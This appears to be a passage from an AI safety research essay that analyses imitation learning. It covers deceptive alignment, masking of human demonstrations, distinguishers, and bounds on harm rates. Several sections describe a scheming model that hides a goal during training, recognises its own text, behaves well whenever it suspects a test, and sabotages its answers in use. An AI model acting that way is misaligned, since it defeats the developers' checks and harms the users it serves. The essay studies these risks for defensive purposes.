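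In a forum discussion started by Grilo (2024), Matthew Barnett accepted the paper's conclusion but not its reasoning. He argued that no one has ever controlled humanity because no one has been able to, so there is "zero data" on what someone with that power would do. Barnett expects imitators to be safe mainly because they will be too weak. Grilo replied that people usually gain power slowly and care less about extra wealth once they have plenty, and that a good imitator would do the same.

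Imitators may not stay weak. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect pure imitation to take a model beyond the people it copies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), however, points out that developers train models on almost everything people have written, and that a model with search and other tools could outdo any single person. If so, the human record is a poor guide to the situations that matter most, though a much better one to tasks people have done countless times, such as giving bicycle advice or reviewing code.

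Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people do want mass death, so safety depends on whom the model copies. Developers can mostly avoid this problem by hiring their own demonstrators, but the contractor who sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose shows that hiring doesn't eliminate it.

### A planner hidden inside the imitator

The deceptive-alignment objection is that training might produce a program with its own goal. The program would imitate people during training to avoid being changed, and pursue its goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter give two main replies.

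First, to help with imitation, such a program only has to understand a computation that ends when the model outputs its prediction. It may know a lot about the outside world, because it has to predict people who live there, but it has never seen its own choices affect that world. The belief that it will survive training and act later is an extra assumption that doesn't improve its predictions.

The second is that training would break down the hidden planner. Another part of the network must work out what a person would do, and during training the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's answer every time. Cohen and Hutter point out that this job requires no computation. Each training step also adjusts the planner's parameters, so training should gradually put those parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter call this "not a knockdown argument", partly because the two parts might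 share parameters in some designs.

Both replies are strongest for a model trained only to imitate, but Greenblatt and Roger assume a model that is already scheming. Such a model might have acquired its aims during earlier reinforcement learning, where its outputs had consequences. The second reply still gives some reason to hope that imitation training would erode those aims, but not that a few thousand demonstrations would be enough.

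*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) describes a danger that doesn't require deception. People plan, so a model that imitates their decisions should learn something like their planning process. It won't learn that process exactly, and its version might lack a human limit. For example, a model imitating a mechanic who orders enough chains for the month might learn to "never run out of chains", with no limit on time or money. Krueger was very uncertain how much this matters and noted that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless.

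Cohen and Hutter reply that the demonstrations themselves rule out unlimited planning, since no human has ever taken over the world to secure supplies for a job, such as chains for a mechanic. A model that planned like a person in most situations and without limits in a few would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data. In the discussion under his post, Krueger called a similar argument very good, but he pictured neural networks learning in jumps. A network might learn to plan before it learned the limits of human planning, and it would be dangerous in between.

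Masking can weaken Cohen and Hutter's reply, because the demonstrations contain the evidence of human limits. The mechanic's remark "I can't tell which from here" shows where the mechanic stops trusting a guess. If a rewriting model deletes such remarks, the trained model has less evidence of where human planning ends.

A commenter under Krueger's post suggested stating the safety argument in terms of distinguishers, meaning anything used to tell the imitator from the person. The claim would be that the two can't be told apart on specified tasks by any distinguisher of a specified kind, given specified information. If the person would never seize control of an AI laboratory and the imitator would, even a weak distinguisher could spot the difference. To catch a subtler plan, a distinguisher might have to be at least as capable as the imitator and able to read its internal states. Krueger doubted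 that anyone would have such an ideal distinguisher in time.

The choice of distinguisher matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes simple classifiers that could tell human from AI text in German by reading language models' activations, although the models' own answers did not reflect this information. Features that marked AI text in one collection could mark human text in another, so a classifier trained on news articles may fail on chat messages. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* addresses the related problem of simulating users, and recommends judging realism with a classifier that reads the full internal state of the model being trained.

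Developers want to prevent the trained model from recognising human episodes, but they want their own checker to detect every harmful departure from human behaviour. Rewriting human and model text in the same way cannot make the two easier to tell apart, and a checker that receives only masked text may miss a difference that was plain in the original. The checker should therefore receive the model's raw output, and ideally its activations, while the trained model receives only masked text.

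### Adding up the sources of harm

A short calculation shows what masking does to the argument. Suppose that

- people do something harmful in a share h of their demonstrations
- the rewriting model makes a harmless demonstration harmful in a share m of cases
- the trained model's output, in the situations that occur in training, differs from the masked demonstrations by a total variation distance e.

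At most a share h + m of the masked demonstrations are harmful. Since e limits the gap for every event, it also limits the gap for harm. The trained model's harm rate is therefore at most

h + m + e

If h is one in a million, m one in 10,000 and e one in 1,000, the limit is 1,101 harmful answers per million, or about one in 900. The demonstrators, whose record is the basis of Cohen and Hutter's argument, contribute one of those 1,101, while the rewriting model contributes 100 and imperfect imitation 1,000. Replacing the demonstrators with people who never give harmful answers would lower the limit only to 1,100, while halving e would lower it to 601.

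The real harm rate could be much lower than this limit, because e also includes harmless differences. For example, a model that uses too many commas has a large e but may never harm anyone. The limit is more worrying for a scheming model, because all of the difference that e measures could be sabotage.

Masking adds m, which includes any traits the rewriting model passes on, but it may also reduce e, because a uniform style is easier to copy. In this calculation, masking lowers the limit only if it reduces e by more than m.

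*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) divides the error in a similar way for a program that repeatedly rewrites machine text to look human. More rounds of rewriting remove what remains of the original machine text, but not the error that comes from learning human style from a limited number of examples.

### Why the mask need not be perfect

The calculation so far covers only situations that occur in training, where a situation means the task and any text already on the page. In use, some situations may be more common. Let f(s) be the probability that the model fails in situation s. This is the same in training and in use, since the model sees nothing except s. If no situation is more than R times as common in use as in training, then

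failure rate in use = Σ P_use(s) f(s) ≤ R Σ P_train(s) f(s)

and the failure rate in use is at most R times the rate in training. This is the same ratio R as in Greenblatt and Roger's argument, now at its highest value in any situation.

The table applies this limit to four invented marks, one at a time. The model's assumed failure rate is one in ten million training situations, Greenblatt and Roger's estimate for deliberate failures.

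| Mark | In human text | In the model's text | R | Highest failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 10% | never | 1.1 | 1 in 9 million |
| Stock phrase | 2% | 20% | 10 | 1 in a million |
| Rare blunder | 0.001% | 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Blunder that people never make | never | 1% | no limit | about 1% |

The model's own peculiarities again matter far more than human slips. The absence of a misspelling raises the ratio only from 1 to 1/0.9.

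The same reasoning applies to identifying authors. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from 2020 that had never been public. If a model could identify demonstrators at the same rate, an answer whose author it couldn't name would be about 2.2 times as common in use as in training (1/0.45), which is mild evidence that the model is in use. If it could name 99% of them, the ratio would be 100.

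Masking helps by lowering R, and an imperfect mask can still help a lot. Reducing R from 1,000 to 10 lowers the limit a hundredfold, even though a classifier might still separate the sources fairly well. Developers can also tolerate a few exceptions. If a share δ of the answers in use contain something that exceeds the limit R, and t is the failure rate in training, the failure rate in use is at most

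R t + δ

Suppose shared rewriting turns all but one in 10,000 of the last row's blunders into ordinary wording, and R is 10 for everything else. Then δ is one in a million, and the limit falls from about 1% to two in a million. The lower limit holds only if the trained model also continues from rewritten text when it is used. Training on short human-written chunks lowers R without rewriting, by putting the model's own text into training.

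Developers can count a long answer as one action or count each word or chunk as a separate action. If the whole answer is one action, the situation is just the task, so assigning tasks at random makes R equal to 1, but e must cover everything the model writes. If each word or chunk is a separate action, e is much smaller, but the situation includes the model's own earlier text, and R can be enormous. Masking mainly helps in the second case.

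### How closely current models match people

An e of one in 1,000 is far below anything researchers have measured for long texts. The distance from human text is close to its maximum for ordinary AI writing, though that writing isn't meant to imitate anyone. Desai and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged only 0.01% of English human-written ones, which requires a distance of at least 0.97.

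Models that have learned only to predict text come much closer to human writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after assistant training by having them continue the same human-written openings at similar lengths. The detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of the continuations as AI-written before that training and 98.5% after it. Part of the gap came from differences in how the models were prompted. In three pairs given the same raw text, assistant training still raised the share flagged by 31 to 90 percentage points.

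In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, models without assistant training scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE when they continued human conversations. MAUVE clusters two collections of text by content and compares how each is distributed across the clusters, and a score of 1 means no measured difference. The paper nevertheless concludes that indistinguishable imitation is still some way off. It also criticises the claim that a GPT model passed the Turing test because judges took it for the human 70% of the time. Judges who reversed their answers would have been right 70% of the time, so the two sources were still distinguishable.

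Fine-tuning on human text helps too. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), it raised one measure of similarity to human social media replies from 0.80 to 0.97 for German and from 0.90 to 0.96 for English. But averages like these can hide large differences. Rosmine (2026), in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 185,000 web texts and counted two simple faults in their output:

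| Source | Contains non-English characters | Three sentences in a row start with the same word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, temperature 0.7 | 1% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, temperature 1 | 36.45% | 16.3% |
| Rosmine's method | 8.1% | 18.6% |

One of the faults alone requires a distance of about 0.36 at either temperature, 360 times the e in the example. Yet even the smallest of these models scored 0.997 on MAUVE after ordinary fine-tuning at its best settings, so a MAUVE score near 1 is weak evidence of close imitation.

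Rosmine's proprietary method did much better, and Pangram classed a sample of 100 of its outputs as entirely human. But the stray characters alone mean the distance is still at least 0.08, and Rosmine says the output would fail a statistical test of its word frequencies. Rosmine trained these small models mostly on a home server, and a frontier developer could presumably get closer.

Length makes close imitation harder. Let K be the amount by which the model's loss on a complete human answer exceeds the lowest possible loss, in nats. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives

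e ≤ √(K/2)

An excess of 0.001 nats per token adds up to K = 1 over 1,000 tokens, which guarantees only that e is at most 0.71. At 2,000 tokens, there is no guarantee. Guaranteeing that e is at most 0.001 for a 1,000-token answer would require an excess of about two billionths of a nat per token. A model that matched the demonstrations that closely would rarely write anything that revealed that it was a model, and developers would hardly need a mask. But nobody can measure K directly, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human writing.

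Two results also suggest that e will be much larger for a long answer than for a short one, though neither measures harm. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) finds in experiments that the uncertainty per token stays stable as human text gets longer but rises in text that models write themselves. On two sets of texts, it rose about as fast for large models as for small ones. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) proves a worst-case limit on the resulting mismatch that nearly triples whenever the length doubles.

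### Whether anyone can bound a rare harm

Developers would have to check many demonstrations to confirm the example's figures for h and m. To show with 95% confidence that people do harm at most once in a million demonstrations, they would need about three million demonstrations without any harmful ones. For an m of one in 10,000, they would need to check about 30,000 rewritten demonstrations against the originals. In both cases, the checkers would have to recognise every harm.

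The assumed m may be too low. In the experiments with radiology reports, paraphrasing changed the certainty of at least 24% of sentences. If only one in 1,000 of these changes were harmful, m would be about one in 4,000 per sentence.

A more basic problem is that the argument needs an upper limit on the distance e, and a classifier can establish only a lower limit. Developers could instead look for harm directly in the trained model's answers. About 3,000 answers without harm would be enough to put the rate of harmful answers below one in 1,000. But a scheming model could behave well whenever it suspected a test, and people can't recognise every bad answer.

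A different kind of imitator could avoid the term e in principle. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator. Suppose one plausible model of the mechanic gives "replace the chain" a probability of 60% and "keep it" 40%, while another gives each 50%. A cautious imitator could take the lower figure for each action, 50% and 40%, and ask the mechanic in the remaining 10% of cases. It would almost never take an action to which either model gave a probability near zero.

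Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks for help less and less often as it learns. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper limit. The reason is easiest to see in the simple version above. If one of the candidate models is right, the lower figure doesn't exceed the true human probability at any step, so the imitator can't write any complete answer more often than the person would. The harmful answers it writes without help therefore occur at a rate of at most h.

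If the imitator learned from masked demonstrations, the limit would be h + m, or 101 per million in the example. Rewriting would cause almost all of the remaining risk. Developers would also have to mask the mechanic's live answers whenever the imitator asked for help.

Nobody has built this kind of cautious imitation for a language model. Michael Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that how to approximate it with practical resources was an open question. Ordinary imitation training has no comparable guarantee, and Greenblatt and Roger say their own method doesn't eliminate rare failures.

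### If the model has no hidden aims

Greenblatt and Roger's catastrophe requires a model that can recognise its own text and is also scheming. If the model has no hidden aims, a typo in the training data doesn't create this danger. Masking then adds the risk m and may remove useful doubts. Drift remains, but developers can treat it by training on the model's own partial answers. Cohen and Hutter's replies to the deceptive-alignment objection therefore also count against masking, at least for a model that has only ever imitated.

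Supporters of masking can answer that even a small probability of scheming justifies the cost. Let p be the probability that the model is scheming and can recognise its own text, and g the share of answers that it would then sabotage. A mask that prevented all of this would avoid harm at a rate of pg and add harm at a rate of m, so it would be worth using if

p > m/g

In Greenblatt and Roger's worst case, g is about 0.99. With an m of one in 10,000, masking is worthwhile if p is above roughly one in 10,000. If the mask worked only a tenth of the time, the threshold would be about one in 1,000. With that same mask, an error-prone rewriting model with an m of 5% would raise the threshold to 50%. Deliberate sabotage would probably do more damage than an accidental rewriting error, and that difference would lower the threshold.

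Even without hidden aims, a model might treat its own text differently, much as the model trained on poisonous fish recipes responded to fishing trips. It could learn to be careful only after human-written text, because all its careful examples followed such text. Masking might prevent this, but so might training on chunks, which leaves the mechanic's words unchanged.

Developers could also reduce the need for masking by starting from a model trained only to predict text. Such models write more like people, and they fit Cohen and Hutter's argument better because no reinforcement learning has taught them to pursue results. However, they are less capable. In *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, Greenblatt and Roger note that GPT-4 was a much worse agent before reinforcement learning, and that developers may need it to get anywhere near human performance.
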